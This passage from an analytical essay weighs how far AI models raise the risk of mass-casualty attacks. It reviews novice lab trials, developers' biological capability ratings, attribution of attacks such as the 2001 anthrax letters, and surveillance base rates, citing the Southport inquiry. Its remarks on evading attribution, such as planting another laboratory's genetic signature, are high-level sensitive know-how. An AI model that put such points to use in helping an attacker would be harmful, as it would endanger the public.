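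Reflection acknowledges in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its planning trial of Beam did not test laboratory skill, troubleshooting, access to materials, or whether the plans would work. The company also compared Beam with a rival model rather than with the internet, a comparison that can show whether releasing one more model adds to the danger, but not how much danger AI models add altogether.

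### A test in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups attempted tasks that together stood in for making a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in techniques, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

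Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Those with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made someone 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a plausible range from 0.7 (meaning AI hindered people) to about 2.4. Forecasters had expected 27 per cent to succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

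Still, nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks of half-days, which gives little reassurance that the work requires long training. They had advantages that an attacker would lack. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, and nobody had to hide from the police. The trial was also too small to settle whether AI helps. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting the effect.

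*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with a choice of materials that people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29, or 41 per cent, finished the task. Under the original count, it had seemed that a lack of manual skill stopped the other 44.

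The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Sixty people had requested materials. If all of them had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This is probably an overestimate, because people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work. But it suggests that a trial with current models would find more uplift, at least on that task.

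### How developers rate their models

Developers have to decide how to release a model before anyone has run the next trial. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

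Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1, the lower threshold, but not CB-2. Anthropic says nobody can be fully confident whether a model has crossed CB-1, so the rating is a precaution and does not prove that a novice could succeed. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological capability.

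The testing behind the September rating helps explain why a model can beat virologists on an exam and still fail to help a beginner. On a test of virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while the experts averaged 0.221. But biologists who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with it gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that were guesses. People who knew enough to challenge the model usually caught such errors, while others carried them forward.

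AI may do more for people who already have some training than for people with none. In one exercise, teams of biologists and AI experts had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Judges could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic found scientists doing worrying biological research with Claude. Five cases are very few, but they fit the idea that AI will give specialists' abilities to other biologists before it gives them to everyone else.

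Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, also fell short of CB-2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's finding that no team using its models in these exercises had yet produced a report scoring above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the company's Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but wants to know what score would have changed it.

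Anyone can use Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Specialised AI tools for biology are much less restricted. BISI reports that 23 per cent of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse and that most of these high-risk tools are open to anyone. It also found that only 3 per cent of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards.

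### Why earlier predictions failed

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that the work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the skill people acquire by doing something and by working beside others who can do it, and on managers who can keep specialists cooperating. She thinks a lack of instructions was never the main obstacle. Even some governments with money and trained scientists achieved much less than they wanted, and secrecy made things worse by cutting scientists off from one another. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed despite the cult's wealth and scientific recruits, as one would expect if she is right.

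Mueller complains that experts keep predicting terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction that do not happen. In 2004 Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade more likely than not if policy did not change. In 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress made a similar forecast for an attack with any weapon of mass destruction, anywhere in the world, by the end of 2013. Neither forecast came true, but both assumed that governments would not do enough to prevent an attack, so Allison and the commission could say that governments had done enough.

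In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), Mueller listed twenty obstacles that a terrorist group would have to overcome to set off a nuclear bomb. If it had an even chance at each, the chance of overcoming all twenty would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

If an attacker has to overcome twenty independent obstacles, with a 50 per cent chance at each, the chance of overcoming all of them is about one in a million. If better advice and equipment raised the chance at each obstacle to 80 per cent, the overall chance would be 0.8²⁰, or 1.2 per cent, about 12,000 times higher. Past failures would not be evidence against this increase, because they reflect the old odds. But the improvement has to reach almost every obstacle to have so large an effect. If it reached only ten, the overall chance would be about one in 9,500. Advice from an AI model may leave some obstacles in place, since the model can explain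 a procedure but cannot supply money or keep neighbours from becoming suspicious.

People disagree about how many of the obstacles are disappearing. Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic skills, so society should not rely on people's inexperience for protection. An AI model can also do some of the coaching that once required a colleague, although the novices' preference for YouTube suggests that text is a poor way to learn manual skills. Automation could matter more than advice because a machine that does the handling removes the need for some of those skills. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not hold once people can combine AI models with tools that automate laboratory work.

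### Capability and motive in the same formula

The formula for at least one attack, 1 − (1 − q)^N, can be extended to allow for failed attempts. If N is the number of capable people, q the share of them who would attack whatever the punishment, and k the chance that an attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one successful attack is

1 − (1 − kq)^N

Mueller's obstacles offer a rough way to choose N. His odds were illustrative and concerned a different weapon, but suppose they give the share of the world's eight billion people who could overcome every obstacle. With even chances at all twenty, about 8,000 people could succeed. If ten obstacles became easier, the number would be about 840,000, and if all twenty did, about 92 million. The table rounds these to 10,000, one million and 100 million.

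The three rates for q come from the estimates of how many people would kill at any cost to themselves. The lowest assumes that, of the people who would become mass shooters at American rates, one in 100 would kill millions. The middle rate is Bostrom's guess, and the highest is the upper estimate for airline pilots who deliberately crash. The table sets k at 10 per cent.

| Share who would attack (q) | 10,000 capable people | 1 million | 100 million |
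|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 140 million | 0.0007% | 0.07% | 7% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 33,000 | 3% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The rates cover a career or a lifetime, so these chances apply over several decades, not per year. They run from about one in 140,000 to near certainty, too wide a range to serve as a forecast. The success rate, k, matters least. In the middle cell, the chance of an attack is 2.6 per cent if k is 2.6 per cent, the lower panel's estimate for Amazon's biological plans, and 39 per cent if k is 50 per cent. Across the table, the number of capable people changes the expected number of attacks by a factor of 10,000, and the share who would attack changes it by a factor of about 4,000.

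The uplift in the Active Site trial would make little difference. If AI multiplied the number of capable people by 1.3, the middle cell would rise from 9.5 to about 12 per cent, or to about 21 per cent at the top of the plausible range. The danger would be much greater if new tools removed enough obstacles to move the world a whole column to the right in the table.

Cutting N or q by the same factor has about the same effect, because the formula depends almost entirely on their product. In the middle cell, reducing the number of capable people to 100,000 lowers the chance of an attack from 9.5 to about 1 per cent, and so does making the wish to attack ten times rarer. Governments and companies can reduce the number of capable people by licensing laboratories, checking suppliers' customers and giving the strongest models only to vetted organisations. Nobody knows how to make people ten times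 less likely to want a massacre, and Bostrom's own example was to halve the number of such people. Restricting access would also burden most people less than constant surveillance, since few ever need the restricted tools.

Access controls do less good if the people who keep access are unusually dangerous. If one in a million capable people would attack, cutting their number from one million to 10,000 reduces the chance of an attack from 9.5 to 0.1 per cent. If the remaining 10,000 are as dangerous as pilots, the chance falls only to 3 per cent. Pilots may be a poor guide to scientists, but who has access matters more as the group gets smaller.

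## Whether attackers can be identified afterwards

Licensing laboratories and vetting customers also give investigators a shorter list of suspects after an attack, which matters for deterring people who count on staying anonymous. Researchers have some evidence about how often attackers stay anonymous.

### The record of terrorist attacks

The political scientists Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, asked whether a government could give terrorists a nuclear weapon and escape blame. They argue that only the hope of anonymity would make this worthwhile, since a leader who did not fear retaliation could attack directly. Because there is no data on nuclear terrorism, they studied more than 18,000 ordinary terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008, using START's Global Terrorism Database. They counted an attack as attributed if the database's researchers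 had identified the perpetrator. Those researchers rely on public sources such as news reports, so an attribution is less reliable than a conviction.

| Attacks | Share attributed |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 deaths | 40% |
| More than 100 deaths | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97% |

The 97 per cent is 36 attacks out of 37. With so few cases, the true rate could be as low as about 86 per cent, which is still high. Lieber and Press think the rate rises with the death toll because governments put more effort into solving deadlier attacks. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a short version of their article, attributes the high rate to phone intercepts, informants, routine detective work and tips from allies rather than laboratory analysis.

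If a state supplied the bomb, investigators would also have to trace the group to its sponsor. Lieber and Press expect this to be easier, because a government would trust only a group it had worked with for years, and intelligence agencies usually know about such relationships. Most groups have only one or two sponsors, and Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. If investigators identified the group 97 per cent of the time and traced it to its sponsor only 80 per cent of the time, a state that attacked the United States through a proxy would face a 78 per cent chance of discovery.

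### What the record leaves out

Terrorists often claim responsibility, which makes their attacks easy to attribute. A reader of *The Sham of All Fears*, Lieber and Press's summary of their study on a political science blog, asked how many of the study's attributions came from admissions. Press had already told another reader that the United States firmly attributed the September 11 attacks to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them, but that is only one case.

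Suppose that attackers claimed responsibility for 50 of 100 attacks that each killed more than 100 people. If investigators identified the culprits in 73 of the 100, including all 50 that were claimed, they solved only 23 of the 50 unclaimed attacks, or 46 per cent. The lower figure is the relevant one for an attacker who does not plan to claim responsibility. The same correction makes little difference to the American and allied cases. Even if attackers had claimed 20 of those 37 attacks, investigators would have solved 16 of the other 17, or 94 per cent.

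Conventional attacks may also be a poor guide to whether a nuclear attacker could be identified, because the explosion would destroy much of the evidence. Lieber and Press reply, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013), that the victim would use every resource it had to find the attacker, and that other governments would rush to show they were not responsible, as Iran and Pakistan did by sharing intelligence after September 11. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, adds that a nuclear weapon has far fewer possible sources than ordinary military equipment. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, which could come from many more laboratories.

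Stolen material would be a more serious problem, because tracing it would lead to a state that never wanted the attack. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), terrorists are more likely to steal material and build a bomb than to receive one from a government. Leah also points out that the supplier might be an individual such as A. Q. Khan.

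Lieber and Press think a hostile regime could not escape retaliation by claiming that thieves had taken its bomb. They are probably right about a regime that its victim already suspects. But Washington might accept that excuse from a useful ally, as its leniency towards Pakistan over Khan's nuclear sales suggests. Press acknowledges that a rogue commander might get hold of a bomb if a regime collapsed, a danger the study did not assess.

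The study also provides little information about people who act alone. Police can intercept a group's calls or recruit one of its members because the members have to communicate, but a lone attacker may tell nobody. The 97 per cent figure also leaves out attacks with fewer than ten deaths, and one of those was the hardest American case of the period.

### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 went to news organisations in New York and Florida and to two senators in Washington. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the five people who died were a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution. The letters ended with "Allah is great", as if Islamists had sent them.

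In the 2001 anthrax attacks, nobody knew at first that a crime had taken place. Doctors mistook the earliest skin infections for spider bites and other minor complaints, and the sender posted the second batch of letters before the FBI had recovered any of the first. Investigators tested 621 mailboxes over almost a year before establishing that the letters came from one in Princeton, New Jersey. A trace of human DNA on one envelope came from an FBI laboratory technician. Over seven years, investigators worked more than 600,000 hours, interviewed over 10,000 witnesses on six continents and looked into 1,040 people.

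Investigators also pursued the wrong man. In August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft named the scientist Steven Hatfill as a person of interest, according to ABC News' *DOJ Settles Hatfill Suit for $5.8 Million* (2008). Hatfill had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, where he had access to the strain of anthrax in the letters. He had also filled several prescriptions for the antibiotic that treats anthrax, though a persistent infection would explain them. In June 2008 the government agreed to pay him and his lawyers $2.825 million and to buy him an annuity of $150,000 a year, without admitting liability (Department of Justice's *Statement of Brian Roehrkasse, Director of Public Affairs, on Department’s Settlement* (2008)). It formally cleared him that August.

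By then, new genetic tests had changed the direction of the inquiry. In 2007 the FBI concluded that the anthrax descended from the contents of a single flask at the Army laboratory. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms where the laboratory kept the flask. Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher, had created its contents and looked after it.

Investigators ruled out the other people with access one by one. Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing and could not give a good reason. Post offices near his home had sold envelopes from the same batch as those used in the attacks. He sometimes drove long distances to post packages under false names. The Princeton mailbox stood outside a building used by a sorority he had been obsessed with since college. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he took an overdose in July 2008. They closed the case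 in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

The case against Ivins never went before a jury. The US attorney said that the evidence would have proved him guilty beyond a reasonable doubt, according to UPI (2008). But the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the scientific evidence weaker than the prosecutors had claimed. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory, a possibility that the FBI had not rigorously explored. The review also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the sender needed, although the prosecutors had counted Ivins's rare expertise against him.

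Congress's auditors, the GAO, reached similar conclusions in *Anthrax* (2014). They found that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its genetic comparisons and did not fully understand how the mutations arose. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, an FBI team had recommended experiments in 2007 to find out whether the mutations might occur elsewhere, but nobody carried them out.

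The missing measurement could greatly affect how much weight a match deserves. Suppose that other evidence leaves 200 equally likely suspects, ten of whom had access to the flask. If anthrax from another source would match one time in 1,000, a match raises the chance that the culprit is among the ten from 5 to 98 per cent. If it would match one time in ten, the chance rises to only 34 per cent.

The FBI replied that the "totality of the investigative process", not science alone, had decided the case (Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches*). The committee had not reviewed the police evidence and took no view on Ivins's guilt. His late nights and the envelopes count against him regardless of the genetics. But investigators examined his life so closely partly because the genetic evidence had implicated him. Anyone who searches the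 lives of 1,040 people will find innocent people with suspicious habits, as the FBI did with Hatfill.

### What laboratories can establish

*Nuclear forensics* means working out the origin and history of nuclear material and, after an explosion, the design of the device. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) describes it as one element in deciding who is responsible. If police seize uranium or plutonium before anyone uses it, American laboratories can determine its composition and how long ago it was last chemically purified. The National Academies warned in 2010 that debris from an unknown bomb is much harder to interpret, and officials would demand answers immediately.

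To trace nuclear material, scientists also need samples or records from possible sources to compare it with, and these collections have gaps. The techniques have improved since 2010, but they have no success rate comparable to those for identifying the attackers in other terrorist attacks, because there has been no terrorist nuclear explosion to trace.

Researchers have measured how accurately computer models can trace engineered DNA to the laboratory that designed it. The models learn which small design choices are typical of a particular laboratory. Most of the research uses plasmids, small DNA molecules from bacteria that laboratories alter and share through a public collection called Addgene. The first attempt with deep learning, a method that finds patterns in large amounts of data, identified the right laboratory 48 per cent of the time, according to *Identifying widespread and recurrent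 variants of genetic parts to improve annotation*. The model in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (2020) reached 70 per cent.

*Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a public contest to match plasmids to the laboratories that made them. The contest used nearly 82,000 plasmids and 1,314 categories, almost all of them single laboratories. The best team's first guess was right 81.9 per cent of the time, and its ten best guesses included the right answer 94.9 per cent of the time. Combining the winning models raised first-guess accuracy to 83.1 per cent. The combined model's list had to be 177 long to have a 99 per cent chance of including the right laboratory. A list that long would not identify a culprit, but it would clear more than 1,100 other laboratories,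 which could spare someone in Hatfill's position years of suspicion.

However, the models' stated confidence is not a reliable guide for a suspect, because in three of the four winning entries it differed from actual accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points. Crook and colleagues also warn that a real case is much harder to work with than a tidy public collection.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025), the public collections lack material from secret laboratories and from high-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous organisms. If there were only a 50 per cent chance that the culprit's laboratory was in the collection, a model that is right 82 per cent of the time about laboratories in the collection would name the right one only 41 per cent of the time.

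Models could instead look for features that laboratories in the same country share. In a 2020 study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology identified the country of origin of plasmids more than 75 per cent of the time, choosing among 33 countries. Attribution may also be possible with less data. Camargo, Soares and Marques (2021), in *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids*, included the right laboratory in their ten best guesses 76 per cent of the time using a tenth of the sequences, compared with 90 per cent using all of them.

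More recently, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest in which teams had 24 hours to search up to 800 terabytes of simulated data for signs that someone had released or altered a pathogen. A DARPA manager said the best teams' methods were "orders of magnitude" better than current tools (*Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale*, 2026). The announcement gives no accuracy rates, and simulated data cannot show how well the tools would work against a real attacker who was trying to mislead investigators.

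Some methods of genetic engineering leave no trace, and a skilled attacker might plant another laboratory's signature. An attacker might also use a natural strain, as in the 2001 anthrax letters, where a model that identifies the designers of engineered DNA would not have helped. Even a correct match identifies only a laboratory, and investigators would still have to work out which of its staff was responsible.

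### How certain is certain enough?

A criminal court needs the most certainty, because prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person carried out the attack. A model whose output cannot be explained is of limited use there, since the defence will ask how the model produced it. Government auditors have also noted the lack of a statistical framework for presenting this kind of evidence in court, according to the news site ExecutiveGov.

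Governments have no fixed standard of proof for deciding whether to retaliate. Lieber and Press ask whether Israel's leaders would spare Iran because of "lingering doubts about sponsorship" if Hezbollah had bombed Israel. Israel's leaders probably would not, which makes the threat of retaliation believable but also means that a government could attack the wrong country. Leaders who relied only on a DNA model that named the right country 75 per cent of the time would attack the wrong one in a quarter of cases. Public anger would make it hard to wait for better evidence. The anthrax letters seemed at first to come from Islamists, and a year later the best-known suspect was an innocent American.

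Deterrence can work with much less certainty, because it depends on what the attacker expects beforehand. Suppose a chemist values poisoning his rivals at $1 million and would give up $20 million to avoid prison. Any chance of punishment above 5 per cent should stop him. If detectives identify the culprit in a quarter of such cases and courts convict half of those identified, his chance of punishment is 12.5 per cent, well above that threshold.

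The chance of being identified deters an attacker only if he knows about it. Lieber and Press argue that American officials weaken deterrence by understating their ability to trace an attack. Even if officials describe the risk accurately, people who think they are cleverer than the police may discount it. If the FBI was right about Ivins, he was an expert who imitated Islamists, drove about three hours to post the anthrax letters, and avoided becoming the main suspect for about six years. Someone planning a similar attack could find that delay encouraging, or could be put off because the FBI kept investigating.

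Identifying the culprit also lets the police stop the next attack. Whoever sent the anthrax letters posted more three weeks after the first batch, and if the sender was Ivins, he remained free for nearly seven years.

Even certain identification would not deter an attacker who expects to die. A French prosecutor publicly blamed Andreas Lubitz for the Germanwings crash within two days, but Lubitz had died in it. Suppose ten people would carry out a massacre if they could remain anonymous, and six of them fear prison while the other four expect to die. Police who could identify every attacker would deter at most the six.

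They might still deter people who help the other four, since prosecutors can charge a surviving supplier, as happened after the Palm Springs bombing.

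## Whether prevention can find the few without harming the many

Some attackers expect to die, so even if police could identify every attacker afterwards, they would still need to find these people before they attack, among millions who will never hurt anyone.

### False alarms

The difficulty depends on the *base rate*, or how common something is in the population being searched. Suppose that 50 of a country's 50 million adults, or one in a million, are planning a massacre. A computer system that monitors everybody flags 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will find 49 or 50 plotters and raise about 50,000 false alarms, roughly 1,000 for each plotter, even though it is right about 99.9 per cent of the population.

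If q is the base rate, d the share of plotters the system detects and f the share of harmless people it flags, then when plotters are rare

false alarms per plotter found ≈ f / (d × q)

Catching 100 per cent of plotters instead of 99 per cent barely changes the number of innocent people flagged for each plotter caught, but cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten cuts that number by the same factor. Bostrom expected a terrified public to accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Even to meet that standard, the system could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 10,000. False alarms also add up over time. In a population of 50 million, wrongly flagging a new 0.1 per cent of people every month would produce 600,000 false alarms a year.

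It would also be hard to check that the system worked. Engineers can measure false alarms by running it on ordinary people, but they need known plotters to measure detection, and there are few. If the system flagged all 20 plotters in a test, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 86 per cent.

Before arresting anyone a computer flags, officers could check for a second sign, such as a recent weapon purchase. Suppose 80 per cent of plotters but only 1 per cent of harmless people show that sign, and a third sign is equally informative.

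| Stage | Plotters left | Harmless people left | Harmless people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 50 | 50 million | 1 million |
| Flagged by the computer | 49.5 | 50,000 | 1,010 |
| Also show the second sign | 39.6 | 500 | 13 |
| Also show the third sign | 31.7 | 5 | Fewer than 1 |

Three mediocre signs together can do what no single test could. But they miss 18 of the 50 plotters, which is intolerable if each could destroy a city. The table also assumes that the signs are independent, yet a harmless person who spends every evening reading about massacres is probably more likely than average to collect knives. If 20 per cent of the harmless people whom the computer flagged also showed the second sign, 10,000 would remain, or about 250 per plotter.

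Checking in stages takes far fewer officers. If a full investigation takes 200 hours, investigating everyone the computer flagged would occupy more than 6,000 officers for a year. If officers first spent two hours on each person and fully investigated only those who showed the second sign, about 130 officers could do the work in the same time, assuming the signs were independent. Most of the harmless people would face only a check of their records, which still intrudes on their privacy, but much less than a raid or detention would.

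Agencies find it hard to drop leads. Mueller and Stewart (2012), in *Civil Liberties, Fear, and Terrorism*, quote an FBI official's fear that it is the lead "you don't take seriously that becomes the 9/11". They point out that the FBI opened 65,000 new files in its search for American Communists in 1972, when the press and public had almost stopped paying attention to them. They also estimate that the United States increased its domestic security spending by more than $1 trillion in the decade after 2001. The extra measures would have had to prevent 333 large car bombings a year to justify this increase.

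That comparison works for ordinary terrorism. Preventing attacks that could kill a million people would justify far more spending if the measures worked, but they would still produce false alarms.

### What lone attackers reveal beforehand

Police would have less need to watch everybody if plotters gave themselves away. In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone. They found no common profile, but in 82 per cent of cases someone else knew about the grievance behind the plot, and in 64 per cent the plotter had told family or friends that they intended to do something violent or otherwise connected with terrorism. The attacks were seldom impulsive, so there was often time to act on a warning.

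The study did not include harmless people who behave in similar ways, so it helps to estimate d, the share of plotters who show a sign, but not f, the share of harmless people who do. Many people have grievances and tell their families about them, but few announce that they are going to kill strangers, so an announcement is probably much stronger evidence than a grievance.

What people look at online is weaker evidence. Hall cites a finding by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, that 9 per cent of users of social video sites had come across material involving radicalisation or terrorism in the previous three months. If one person in a million were a plotter, only about one in 90,000 of those who had seen such material would be a plotter, even if every plotter had seen it. Hall says no algorithm can scan everyone's communications and tell "who is an attacker and who is a fantasist".

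Relatives know how a person usually talks, and they report a threat only when something seems different. Police who respond to these reports are therefore searching a much smaller group with a much larger share of would-be attackers, though they still depend on someone being willing to call.

### How police found earlier plots

Studies of American plots suggest that tips like these matter more than mass monitoring. In *Building on Clues* (2010), Kevin Strom and colleagues examined 86 foiled and completed plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. Observations by the police or the public led to the discovery of more than 80 per cent of the foiled plots. Investigators found almost one in five while looking into apparently unrelated crimes. But lone plotters carried out their plans nearly twice as often as groups did.

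Erik Dahl reached a similar conclusion in *The Plots that Failed* (2011), a study of 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets over about 25 years. He found that authorities usually stopped plots because they had precise information about them, often from informants, undercover officers or the public. After September 2001, many people had instead thought the remedy was for analysts to "connect the dots" between scattered pieces of information.

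Tips can also be useless. New York's "If You See Something, Say Something" campaign produced tens of thousands of tips, and according to Mueller and Stewart none led to a terrorism arrest. I suspect the difference is that a friend who has heard a plan knows far more than a stranger who sees an abandoned bag.

Another weakness of studies of foiled plots is that they count only the plotters police caught. Mueller and Stewart describe most of the home-grown plotters caught in the United States as flaky or almost absurdly incompetent. Careful plotters may be harder to find by the same methods, and some of the incompetent ones might never have attacked anyone.

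After 2001 the US National Security Agency also collected records of most phone calls made in the country, including the numbers and times but not what people said. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government body, reported that it could not find a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

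Two of the five board members opposed ending the programme, partly because investigators could also use its records to help rule out an American connection to a foreign plot. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. In a separate July 2014 report, the board found that another programme, aimed at particular foreigners abroad, had helped discover and disrupt specific plots.

The phone records were only a partial test of universal surveillance, because analysts followed the contacts of a number they already suspected instead of scanning the whole population for signs of a plot. Even so, if each phone had 75 new contacts, three steps from one suspect would reach more than 420,000 numbers. Phone records also reveal little about someone who plots alone and tells nobody. Bostrom's cameras would record much more, but they would also have the false-alarm problem.

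### The Southport attack

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old with a kitchen knife attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. He murdered three girls, Alice da Silva Aguiar, Bebe King and Elsie Dot Stancombe, and wounded eight other children and two adults. The Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, traced warnings about him back almost five years.

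The first came from the boy himself in October 2019, when, aged 13, he told the helpline Childline that he wanted to kill a pupil who he believed had bullied him, and that he was taking a knife to school. Childline alerted the National Crime Agency, which alerted Lancashire Police, and officers visited his home that night. He admitted carrying a knife to school about ten times. The police referred him to the county council and told the school, which expelled him.

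Staff at his next school, a unit for excluded pupils, did the most to raise the alarm. When the deputy head asked why he had taken a knife to his old school, he answered "to use it". He looked up school shootings during a lesson. The school asked a mental health service for help, but the service declined because his family doctor was in a neighbouring area. On 4 December the school warned the police of "potential for a serious incident" if he did not get the right support. A week later he returned to his old school with a knife and a hockey stick, meaning to kill the boy he blamed. When staff chased him, he hit another pupil with the stick.

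Fulford thinks that by then every agency involved should have seen that he posed a high risk to others, but none took charge of that risk.

| Agency | What it learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent, the programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism | Three referrals from his school between December 2019 and April 2021 | Closed all three |
| Youth justice service | His conviction for the hockey stick attack | Supervised him for ten months, lowered his risk from medium to low and closed the case |
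| Forensic mental health service | A referral after the hockey stick attack | Closed the case in March 2020 without a structured assessment of the risk to others |
| Child mental health service | Repeated referrals, and later the fact that he had carried a knife on a bus | Treated his anxiety, recorded in February 2024 that he posed no risk to others, and discharged him six days before the attack |
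| Council children's services | Reports from police, schools and his parents | Passed him between teams and repeatedly closed the case |
| Lancashire Police | Five calls to his home, and the knife on the bus | Sent referrals to the council but did not arrest him |

The best chance to stop him was probably on 17 March 2022, when he went missing and officers found him on a bus with a kitchen knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone so that his social media accounts would disappear, and he mentioned making poison. The next day he told a mental health worker that he had wanted to get arrested for that reason. The threat of arrest would stop most people, but being arrested was part of his plan.

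Two probationary constables, who knew very little about his past, took him home. The force blamed his mental health and closed the criminal investigation. He already had the materials for a poison in the house and an al-Qaeda manual on his computer. Fulford concludes that if the agencies had properly understood his history, the police would have arrested him and in all probability searched his home.

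The agencies had much of that history but failed to share it. The youth justice service apparently did not know that he had said he meant to use the knives. His next school received his file but did not open it until after the attack. Staff in several agencies also excused his violence because he was autistic. Fulford stresses that autism in general has no link to violence, but finds that this boy's particular traits increased the danger. Mahmood told Parliament that Prevent should have sent him to a panel of local agencies. Contrary to the guidance at the time, officers decided against it because he had no fixed ideology. They also judged each referral separately.

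His parents knew things that no agency did. On 22 July 2024 his father begged a taxi driver not to take him to his old school, believing there was a knife in his son's bag. The parents then saw some of the weapons he had collected, but they did not call the police because they feared the authorities would take him into care or custody. When he left the house again a week later, his mother had found an empty knife packet, and they still did not call. Fulford is sure the attack would not have happened if they had reported what they knew.

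These parents faced much the same decision as Owen's sister does when she finds his notebook. Dragu and Polborn assume in their model that people help less when they expect harsh treatment, and the parents' silence fits that assumption. But a promise of gentler treatment might not have persuaded them to speak, since they had also hidden information from social workers who were offering help.

No agency knew about the violent material the Southport attacker was watching or the machetes he had bought with other people's driving licences. Fulford believes that seeing what he did online would have revealed how dangerous he was. The inquiry's second phase will therefore consider new powers to monitor or restrict internet use, but Fulford wants to limit them to young people who have already been seriously violent and show signs of a fascination with violence. This limit is compatible with Hall's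 scepticism about scanning everyone, because a boy's browsing history is weak evidence of danger by itself and much stronger evidence if he has already taken a knife to school to kill someone.

Universal monitoring was unnecessary in this case because the boy had identified himself at 13, and the police had a second chance when they caught him with a knife. The agencies lacked someone whose job was to put the facts together and act on them.

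Fulford was judging with hindsight, but officials at the time had to distinguish this boy from others with alarming files who never killed anyone. Hall reports that Prevent received 162 referrals about possible school massacres in the year to March 2024. Panels discussed 31 and adopted 19 as cases. If one of the 162 would eventually kill, supervising them all would burden 161 harmless people for one killer, a worse ratio than Bostrom's hundred to one. But regular visits from one responsible caseworker with access to the whole file would do far less harm than prison.

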